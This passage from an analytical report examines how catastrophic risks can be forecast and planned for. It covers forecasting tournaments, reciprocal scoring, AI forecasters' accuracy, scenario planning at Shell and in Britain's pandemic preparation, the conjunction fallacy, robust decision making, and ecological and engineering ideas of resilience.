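It is hard to find 300 comparable questions. This might be possible for military coups, because there are nearly 200 countries and each year gives a new outcome. For nuclear war, an organiser could ask each year about each pair of the nine nuclear-armed states, and whether they will fight a nuclear war. There are 36 pairs, so collecting 300 outcomes without a war would take a little over eight years. But Britain and France are hardly comparable with India and Pakistan, and one crisis could raise the danger for several pairs at once. The 300 outcomes would therefore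 provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones.

It is hard to think of even a poor set of this kind for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with an election forecaster who has an excellent record and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record is no reason to believe this, because skill at forecasting elections doesn't indicate skill at forecasting alien landings.

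They also point out that scoring rules penalize errors unevenly. Overestimating a rare event barely hurts a forecaster's score, but giving it a probability of zero brings an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule if the event happens, and no later success can make up for that. They infer that a forecaster who is unsure should report the high end of their range of probabilities.

This overstates the problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for reporting the average, 0.37%, not the highest value. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a footnote but suggest that the median, here 0.1%, might better match what we mean by a person's belief. The average is better for making decisions, though, because it is the chance of the event once the forecaster's own doubt is included. So such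 forecasts are high because of careless guesses at the top of the range, which the rule does little to discourage, and not because of the rule itself.

### The 2022 tournament's resolved questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared forecasts by superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The tournament originally had 59 questions, and the institute's count is presumably higher because many of them asked about several dates. The resolved questions covered AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

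Superforecasters and specialists in the tournament were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and specialists both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

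However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Predicting no change is right about a rare catastrophe in almost every year, so a good score on such questions is little evidence that a person would see one coming.

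The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports combining forecasts, at least when people make different mistakes. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave 24.6%. But the specialists were less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram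 in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The specialists seem to have expected faster change in general, which made their AI forecasts more accurate but worsened their hydrogen forecast.

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but participants' accuracy had a correlation close to zero with their estimates of every long-term risk it examined. Skill may still matter for long-run forecasts, because accuracy on 38 questions is a rough measure of it and would hide a weak link. For now, though, nobody can use these results to choose between the specialists' 3% estimate for extinction caused by AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

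More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Even a "yes" would be evidence about how fast AI is progressing, and would leave open how dangerous AGI is.

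### Paying people to predict one another

An organiser can't pay anyone for a correct forecast of extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives a smaller example. A company asks an adviser how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The adviser's best strategy is to say zero, because a bankrupt company won't pay.

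Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its forecasts about 2100, avoids this problem by paying people before the outcome is known. The organisers divide forecasters into separate teams and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If both teams are careful, the best way to predict the other team's median should be to work out the truth.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they are rewarded for agreeing, all three can win by saying zero. Karger and colleagues argue that the careful answer wins if everyone knows that at least one member of the group will do the work. The forecasters must also expect careful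 people to reach the same answer, but specialists and superforecasters who argued about AI for four months did not reach the same answer.

In the team's main test, an experiment on members of the public, predicting superforecasters' answers (reciprocal scoring) worked about as well as competing on accuracy (direct scoring). The questions covered such things as COVID-19 cases, the price of oil and the weather at the end of June 2021, the same month as the experiment. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores for the two methods were −0.52 and −0.53, compared with −0.34 for people whose prizes depended on a random draw. On a second measure, which also graded the width of people's ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than direct scoring.

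Lehmann points out that this experiment didn't test the method as designed. The participants predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters instead of those of a team like their own. They may have treated the panel's forecasts as a stand-in for the truth, which a team of equals wouldn't provide.

In 2020 the researchers used two matching teams, each of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records, to estimate how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams did not communicate with each other, but they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their agreement did not guarantee accurate forecasts of the pandemic's course. Their combined median forecast for American deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by late September.

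Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann describes a game that players win by attaching the same label to a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should still write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding some obscure report, the chance that none of them finds it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. This works for facts that others could look up, but it doesn't help a forecaster with an unusual theory that happens to be right.

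After the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. On average, they put the difference at about 15%, which is small compared with the eightfold gap between specialists and superforecasters on AI.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of paying for answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence was still too sparse and weak to recommend any for practical use. More encouragingly, Atanasov and colleagues found in 2025 that people forecast low-probability events more accurately when they were scored against a group's combined forecast than when they weren't paid for accuracy. This scoring worked about as well as the Brier score.

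Narayanan and Kapoor warn that later estimates could converge without any new evidence. The median forecasts from 2022 are now public, so anyone who enters a similar tournament can start from 0.38% or 3%, make a small adjustment and expect others to do the same. This problem will grow as the forecasts are used more.

### AI forecasters

A computer program could answer 110,000 questions, which no person could. The questions would still need events to settle them, so AI doesn't remove the shortage of catastrophes. But a test that large could show whether a forecaster estimates small probabilities well for ordinary events. AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people on short-term questions.

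Metaculus, the forecasting website, compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points a question, down from 1.25 in spring 2026 and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the latest one would appear by chance about 93% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

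These are ordinary questions that are settled quickly. Examples in *FutureEval Spring Results* include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The professionals answered 99 questions that season, far too few to show how well either side forecasts events with a 0.1% chance.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that chance could explain the gap between superforecasters and several AI systems on its benchmark. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warns that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare them with newer systems becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a fundamental flaw. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has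 an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

Part of the benchmark also uses questions from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had demonstrably beaten the price they were shown, after allowing for the number of comparisons. A system can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the market price, but that method doesn't help with events that have no market.

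More capable language models may also be worse at the kind of forecast that matters most for disasters. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for ranges instead of single probabilities. They showed the models the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics and asked how many new infections there would be up to 210 steps later. In each simulation, public health measures then brought the epidemic under control. Models that scored higher on general benchmarks gave worse forecasts. When the researchers replaced the explosive growth with steady growth followed by a similar drop, the more capable models did better.

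The error was in the upper tail. More capable models detected the exponential growth and raised their high estimates to follow it, but barely changed their low estimates. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the 2008 crisis and hyperinflation. In one test on Brazil's inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's answer mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

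Most AI benchmarks would miss this failure because they ask yes-or-no questions. Suppose the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, and the answer turns out to be no. Two models that each gave a 10% chance get the same Brier score, even if one thought the worst case was 2,000 cases and the other thought it was two million. To grade the whole forecast, Merrill and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score,

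$$\int \left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the result will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual result. The term $\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$, and 0 otherwise. The formula in effect adds up Brier scores for every possible threshold, so the two-million estimate gets a far larger penalty than the other. When the researchers converted the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers, the more capable models no longer looked worse, and on some data they looked better.

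Telling the models what the numbers described reversed the effect for COVID-19 and reduced it for house prices, but made no difference for hyperinflation. There was no such effect for influenza, which grew less explosively.

The researchers also tested the models on 1,339 measles seasons in American states and territories from 1928 to 1962, without picking out the severe ones. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse from about 12 weeks ahead. Their high estimates were closer to the seasonal peaks, but much too high for the ordinary seasons that made up most of the record. A hospital preparing for its worst season might want those estimates even though they scored worse overall.

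## What do scenarios offer when probabilities are weak?

Planners who don't trust any probability estimate for a disaster can still describe several ways it might unfold and check how their plans would cope with each. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, did this for nuclear war in the 1950s. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), Kahn described different routes to a war with the Soviet Union to convince the U.S. Air Force that they could end very differently. He called these imagined sequences of events scenarios and insisted that they were not predictions.

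### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

The best-known scenarios are those the French economist Pierre Wack and his colleague Edward Newland developed at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Since 1965 Shell had planned six years ahead with a system that assumed existing trends would persist. Then a company study of the world in 2000 found that expansion could not continue and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how Shell looked for another way to plan.

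Wack first combined two obvious uncertainties about France, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. The four resulting scenarios didn't help with any decision. Four scenarios for the whole world, in 1971, also gave Shell's managers nothing to act on. One continued existing trends, and the others had higher taxes on oil, slow economic growth, or a shift to coal and nuclear power.

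Wack concluded that planners should first separate what is already settled from what is uncertain. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, a flood will reach the foothills within two days and Benares several days later. Planners can predict the flood because the rain has already fallen. Wack called such facts predetermined elements.

Wack's team studied the oil market by asking what each exporting country would want. Some, like Saudi Arabia, had huge reserves but could not usefully spend much more money. Others could spend it but had smaller reserves. No country had both a reason to pump much more oil and enough oil to keep doing so, while the United States, Europe and Japan needed more imports every year. The team concluded that a large price rise was coming, but that its timing and governments' responses were uncertain.

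In 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, and the scenarios differed in how consuming countries reacted. In the B family, there was enough oil. The team included the B family mainly to show managers how much they took for granted in their usual plans. One B scenario required what the team called three miracles. Companies would have to find large reserves in every oil region at once, exporters would have to pump as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supplies.

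Senior managers were impressed, but Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the scenarios. In 1973 the team rewrote them around managers' own concerns and treated the disruption as certain. The team also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Arab exporters imposed their embargo that October.

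The main evidence for the method's most famous success is an account by Wack, who ran the project. Wack writes that the embargo itself convinced any managers who still had doubts. According to *Harvard Business Review*'s introduction to the article, Shell was prepared for the crisis but not for its timing. We cannot observe how Shell would have done without scenarios.

### Why the scenarios had no probabilities

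Shell's kind of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future" (Harvard Business Review, 2013). Wack thought the main danger of statistical forecasts was that they were usually right, so managers relied on them right up until conditions changed. Scenarios with percentages attached would look like more forecasts, and managers would plan for the most likely one and ignore the rest. Millett adds that teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on how probable it is.

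Ian Wilson, who developed scenarios at General Electric at about the same time, did attach probabilities, but later gave them up under Wack's influence. Other planners kept them, including the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation. Its method used up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes. Experts gave each outcome a starting probability and judged how much it would raise or lower the chance of every other outcome. A program then worked out which combinations of outcomes came up most often.

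Millett, who managed more than 100 such projects, argues that managers never treat scenarios equally anyway and favor the ones that make the company look good. Asking for probabilities makes people state their assumptions and can force them to consider a likely scenario they dislike.

Some of Wack's followers reply that planners should treat all the scenarios as equally likely. But that still assigns each scenario a probability, one that depends on how many scenarios the planners happen to write. Keynes made the same kind of objection to the principle of indifference. Wack's own team also judged how likely its scenarios were. It called the A family the more likely one, and it dismissed the three-miracles scenario partly because Shell's geologists gave each region only a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If there were three independent regions, the chance of success in all of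 them would be $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. Planners can reasonably leave out exact percentages that would be guesses, but they still need some idea of which scenarios are too unlikely to spend money on.

### Do scenarios improve judgment?

Companies and governments have used scenarios for more than half a century, with little testing of whether they work. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most writing on scenario planning explains how to do it and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research and also reported a shortage of evidence. One field study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

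Two early experiments on scenarios contradicted each other. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less overconfident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of things like world population. Only the 1996 experiment had a control group.

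Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested experts instead of students. They ran three workshops at American transport agencies, which wanted advice on investments in highways, ports and railways for the next 30 years. Each expert judged the investments before the workshop, after a morning spent on one scenario, and again after hearing about all the scenarios.

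Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. In one workshop, their average confidence was 81.1% before they used the scenarios and 81.4% after. But more than half of the individual judgments changed, and the experts came to prefer flexible plans. In the third workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. That workshop had only 27 experts, and none of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice.

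More worryingly, in the morning session, experts' views of what to build for the next 30 years depended partly on which scenario they happened to receive. The organisers had assigned scenarios at random within each type of organisation. If an investment proved useful in an expert's scenario, 63% of the judgments that changed became more favourable to it. If it proved wasteful, 69% became less favourable.

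None of these experiments measured whether the decisions turned out better, and for a 30-year investment nobody could know yet. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, defend such experiments against critics who doubt that they resemble real planning, but accept that no single experiment can settle the matter. *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a modified method led people to expect extreme outcomes. That is useful, but people who expect a surprise may still prepare badly for it.

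### The conjunction fallacy

Adding details to a story often makes it seem more likely, but each detail either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, because the probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the probability of the whole sequence is $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

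People regularly make this mistake, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their best-known example is Linda, who is 31, outspoken and concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Training does not prevent the error. In a similar problem, 83% of 32 graduate students ranked "an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby" above "plays jazz for a hobby", according to a passage quoted in a comment on LessWrong's *Conjunction Fallacy*.

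Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect with disasters. They asked some people for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and others for the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake. At a conference of forecasters in 1982, one group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group gave an average of 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension.

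The forecasters have a partial defence, because each saw only one version of the question. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had not considered. If so, the mistake was in the 0.14% estimate, which was too low because people had failed to imagine how the break could happen. Scenarios are meant to correct that kind of failure. But the two averages alone don't show which was further from the truth. A planner can reduce the problem by asking the same people for both probabilities and pointing out that the broader event must be at least as likely.

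The error is also far from universal. Costello and Watts (2017) note that 80% or more of judgments show it for some events, but 10% or fewer do for others. In a Tversky and Kahneman problem about heart attacks, the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 people fitted each description instead of what percentage.

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work because of this bias. A vivid story makes people take seriously an outcome they would have dismissed, which offsets their overconfidence. An experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues counted against this explanation, though they don't regard it as decisive. If Schoemaker is right, the method helps only when people hear several stories, because the same bias would make them overconfident in a single one.

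### Britain's single pandemic

For years, British governments planned for a pandemic around one "reasonable worst case", an official term for the worst plausible version of a threat, and that case was an influenza pandemic. The 2011 strategy assumed that a new influenza virus would spread whatever the government did, and described trying to stop it as a waste of public health resources. Official assessments listed other new diseases separately, as much smaller threats. In the 2017 National Risk Register, its public list of dangers, the government expected an emerging infectious disease to make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100.

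In October 2016 more than 950 people from government, the health service and local authorities took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population expected to fall ill and between 200,000 and 400,000 people expected to die. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Among other weaknesses, it found that care homes and other social services could not support the patients hospitals would need to discharge.

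Cygnus was a good test of the influenza plan, and the weakness it exposed in social care mattered in 2020. But because the exercise started in week seven, nobody had to decide whether to close borders, trace contacts or try to stop the disease. Officials had considered some of these questions eight months earlier in Alice, a smaller exercise about an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus. The government's main plan was still the one for influenza.

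The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Ministers and officials had relied too much on a single scenario, had planned to cope with a disease's effects instead of preventing its spread, and had paid too little attention to people who were already vulnerable. The report recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk instead of a single worst case.

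COVID-19 was imaginable, since officials had rehearsed an outbreak of a related virus. It was also sensible to prepare for influenza, which had caused four pandemics since 1900. The mistake was to assume the most likely disease when deciding questions whose answers depended on the disease, such as whether contact tracing was worthwhile. A second scenario, with a virus that spread more slowly and had no antiviral drug, would have led officials to consider that question before 2020.

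The 2025 edition of the National Risk Register still builds each entry around a reasonable worst case, though it also describes variations. It rates how likely that case is to occur within five years, or within two years for deliberate attacks, on a five-point scale:

| Score | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Broad bands suit such rough estimates better than a figure like 7.3%. A pandemic scores 4, which works out at between 1% and 5.6% a year. That overlaps with the range Marani and colleagues gave for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza. However, a single score for the worst case doesn't show how likely milder or different versions are, and the Inquiry's criticism was about those.

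### Running a plan through many futures

Writing four or five scenarios by hand will always leave out most possibilities. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed using computers to examine far more, in a book called *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Their method, now called robust decision making, starts from a plan and looks for what would make it fail. It has five steps:

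1. The people responsible state their goals, the plans open to them and the things they are unsure about, such as rainfall or population growth.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of uncertain values each time. Each combination is one future.
3. They search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common.
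4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.
5. They compare the plans that remain and choose one that does acceptably in most futures, even if it is not the best in any.

The usual measure is regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose a town must choose a reservoir. The table gives invented total costs in millions of dollars, including those of any water shortages, with regret in brackets.

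| Plan | Wet future | Average future | Dry future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reservoir | 100 (0) | 150 (0) | 500 (200) | 200 |
| Large reservoir | 300 (200) | 300 (150) | 300 (0) | 200 |
| Small reservoir that the town can enlarge | 130 (30) | 180 (30) | 340 (40) | 40 |

The reservoir that can be enlarged is never the cheapest, but it is always within $40 million of the cheapest. The town can then consider probabilities. Compared with the enlargeable reservoir, the plain small one saves $30 million if the future is not dry and costs an extra $160 million if it is. The small one therefore has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a dry future is below 30/190, or about 16%. The town only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 16%, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

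Lempert and David Groves (2010) applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency serving an area east of Los Angeles. They tested its existing 25-year plan against about 200 futures. The plan became very expensive under three conditions: much less rain, a larger than expected effect of climate change on the water the agency imports, and less rain soaking into the ground. Letting the agency monitor conditions and adjust the plan removed 72% of the high-cost results. Combining this with storing more groundwater and speeding up a recycling programme removed more than 80%.

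These percentages are shares of simulated futures, not probabilities. If a plan fails in 60% of the futures, treating 60% as its chance of failing assumes that all the futures are equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again. The results also depend on the model and the ranges people choose for its inputs. An earthquake that broke the agency's pipelines would not appear among the failures unless someone had included earthquakes. Similarly, Britain's influenza plan could have passed thousands of simulations of influenza pandemics without being tested against any other disease.

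Bank stress tests use scenarios more simply. Regulators write one or a few severe scenarios, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculate whether each bank would have enough capital left. This lets them identify banks that would struggle in a recession without predicting when one will come. In 2009 the U.S. Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banking companies, estimated that they could lose about $600 billion over two years, and required ten of them to raise about $75 billion.

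A stress test can miss risks that its scenario leaves out. The Federal Reserve's 2022 test assumed a severe recession with very low interest rates. Rates instead rose steeply, which cut the value of the bonds that banks held, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The bank was not yet part of the tests, but that scenario would not have exposed its main weakness. The Federal Reserve has since added exploratory scenarios, including one in which rates rise.

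### Separating the story from the price

Robust decision making needs a model, and nobody has a trustworthy one for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose combining scenarios with probabilities, with different people responsible for each. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, would then estimate how often to expect each catastrophe and how much damage it would do. The organisers would publish the story and the estimates, then repeat the process with a new story.

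They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each new story moves one from the last group to the second. For a given kind of catastrophe, the expected loss per year is

$$\lambda \times \xi$$

where $\lambda$ is how often it happens and $\xi$ is the average damage. If underwriters expect an event once in 1,000 years with damage of $200 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who studies only past events leaves this out, unless the idea happens to occur to them anyway. If they notice 30% of such risks, they miss on average 70% of the loss, or $140 million a year in this example.

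Carpenter and colleagues separate writing a scenario from judging its probability mainly because a frightening story can make people overestimate how likely it is. Underwriters who did not write the story can be sceptical, and may conclude that a plausible-sounding catastrophe has almost no chance of happening. This is a sensible defence against the conjunction fallacy, though Carpenter and colleagues do not test it. They also concede that underwriters may be as anxious as the writers, in which case the process would exaggerate the danger.

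Something similar already happens with terrorism. Under a federal insurance programme, the U.S. Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The Treasury specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction, which helps insurers add up the damage because they can look up which buildings and workers they cover there. But insurers estimate only losses in this exercise, so it is a precedent only for the easier half of the proposal. To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, underwriters would have no more past cases to count than the superforecasters and specialists whose estimates differed eightfold.

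The detail also makes a probability harder to interpret. The chance of a bomb at that corner at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 was practically zero. An underwriter would have to price a broader class, such as any radioactive attack on an American city, and someone would have to choose its breadth. If the class is too narrow, the total risk looks tiny, and if two classes overlap, the same attack is counted twice.

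Carpenter and colleagues list other limits. Storytellers may keep returning to familiar or dramatic dangers, and attackers could learn from published stories. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might choose a harmful action that no one had written about, so they suggest keeping some stories private. They also warn that analysts who have priced many catastrophes could become complacent about those nobody has imagined.

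Scenarios may be worth writing even if underwriters price them poorly. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Working through the attack step by step shows where someone could intervene, for instance by monitoring requests to the model or checking laboratory supplies. A government can compare the cost of those measures with the damage they would prevent, and some may be cheap enough to adopt at almost any probability the underwriters estimate.

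## What is resilience, and why do governments pursue it?

Much of what governments now call resilience consists of measures that are useful whatever caused the emergency. Spare hospital beds, for example, would help after a nerve-agent attack or an earthquake, while checking orders for laboratory chemicals might stop the attack but would be no use in an earthquake. The idea of resilience came from ecology, where it had a more precise and slightly different meaning.

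### Lake trout and spruce forests

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished two properties that ecologists had tended to treat as one. Stability is a system's ability to return to its usual state after a disturbance, so the most stable system returns fastest and fluctuates least. Resilience is the ability to absorb disturbance and persist. A system can be highly resilient but not very stable, or the reverse.

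Lake Michigan's trout were stable without being resilient. Fishermen caught about six million pounds of them a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches rose noticeably for four years, then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, apparently triggered the collapse, even though there were very few lampreys at the time. Holling argued that decades of fishing had left the trout unable to bear even a few extra deaths, so something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not.

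Holling pictured such a system as moving inside a bowl with a slice cut out of its rim, like the ball in a bowl that climate scientists use to explain tipping points. Stability depends on how strongly the sides push the system back towards the bottom, while resilience depends on the width of the bowl and the height of the lowest point on its rim. Fishing lowered the rim, but this didn't show in the catch until the trout population collapsed.

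The forests of eastern Canada, by contrast, are very unstable, and they keep their mix of trees because of outbreaks of an insect called the spruce budworm. The budworm is very rare for decades, then multiplies after several dry years and destroys the mature fir trees. There had been six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks the fir crowds the spruce and birch, and without the budworm it would eventually eliminate them.

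Managers who try to hold a fish catch or a water supply constant may therefore make a collapse more likely. Holling advised them to keep their options open and assume that future events will be unexpected. This approach requires only the ability to design systems that can absorb whatever happens, and "does not require a precise capacity to predict the future".

Holling admitted that the examples were a biased sample, because few ecosystems had long records. Resilience is also not always desirable. On some overgrazed land in the American West, shrubs and trees replaced the grass and stayed after ranchers removed the cattle. That shrubland is resilient, but the ranchers preferred the grass. And a forest persists partly by losing most of its mature fir, while a government can't ask its citizens to accept similar losses.

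### Anticipation against resilience

The idea reached engineering partly through Amory and L. Hunter Lovins. In their book *Brittle Power*, they called for a "design science of resilience" for energy systems and credited Holling, according to Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made resilience part of a general argument about risk. In *Trial Without Error*, a 1979 letter to *American Scientist* written days after the Three Mile Island accident, he objected to the demand that new technologies be guaranteed against mistakes before anyone tries them. He argued that people learn from errors, so a society that permits none stops learning how to be safe.

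In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky developed the argument into a choice between anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, and resilience, which means coping with dangers once they have appeared. Forbes ASAP's *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (1997) quotes two of the book's medical examples. Banning the sale of a drug is anticipation, while a drug industry that can develop new treatments for new diseases is a form of resilience.

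The argument for resilience is partly about cost, because far more disasters are possible than will ever happen. Suppose a country faces 100 possible disasters, exactly one of which will strike and do $50 billion of damage. Preventing any one of them costs $1 billion, so preventing all 100 would cost twice as much as the damage. A general emergency service costs $10 billion and halves the damage from whichever disaster strikes, saving $25 billion for a net gain of $15 billion. But if forecasters can name five candidates, with a chance $q$ that the right one is among them, preventing those five has an expected net gain of $50q-5$ billion. That beats the emergency service if $q$ is above 40%.

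According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky similarly preferred anticipation only where people can both predict the change and know what to do about it. If either is missing, a government may spend heavily on the wrong danger or make things worse. In a 1988 review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman wrote that anticipation is worthwhile for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, while a general capacity to respond may be cheaper for unfamiliar ones. Wildavsky did not want to abandon anticipation altogether, and the 1979 letter conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload the ability to respond.

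The most disputed part of the theory is the "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole system stays safe only if its parts face risks and sometimes fail. Wildavsky used it to argue against state rescues of large firms. Short objected that this gives too little weight to who bears the losses, since people harmed by someone else's experiment may get little of the benefit. Short also rejected Wildavsky's claim that new technologies must do more good than harm because society keeps getting safer. Part of that improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation.

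Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. That exception is important because it covers nuclear war and the worst pandemics, which are among the hardest disasters to forecast.

### Robust, resilient and antifragile

In 2004, fourteen safety researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, for the first symposium on resilience engineering. The field studies how people keep hospitals, aircraft and power plants working when something unexpected happens. Its researchers examine routine work as well as accidents, because they think workers usually keep a system safe by making the same kinds of adjustments that occasionally cause an accident.

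*The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* defines a resilient system as one that can adjust before, during or after a disturbance and continue to perform as required. Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, says this takes four abilities: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. Resilience engineers therefore count anticipation as part of resilience, whereas Wildavsky contrasted the two. Some of the later argument about whether resilience can replace forecasting comes from these different definitions.

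Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, found that people use "resilience" to mean four things: recovering from a shock, being robust, stretching to meet a surprise that exceeds what the system was built for, or staying adaptable over the long run. Robustness is the ability to withstand a shock without changing, and engineers usually have to foresee the shock to design for it.

Robustness and quick recovery can conflict. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of power-line poles. Composite poles are more robust than wooden ones, but they cost more and make recovery harder. A utility that buys them should lose fewer poles in an ordinary storm, but may take longer to restore power after a storm strong enough to bring them down.

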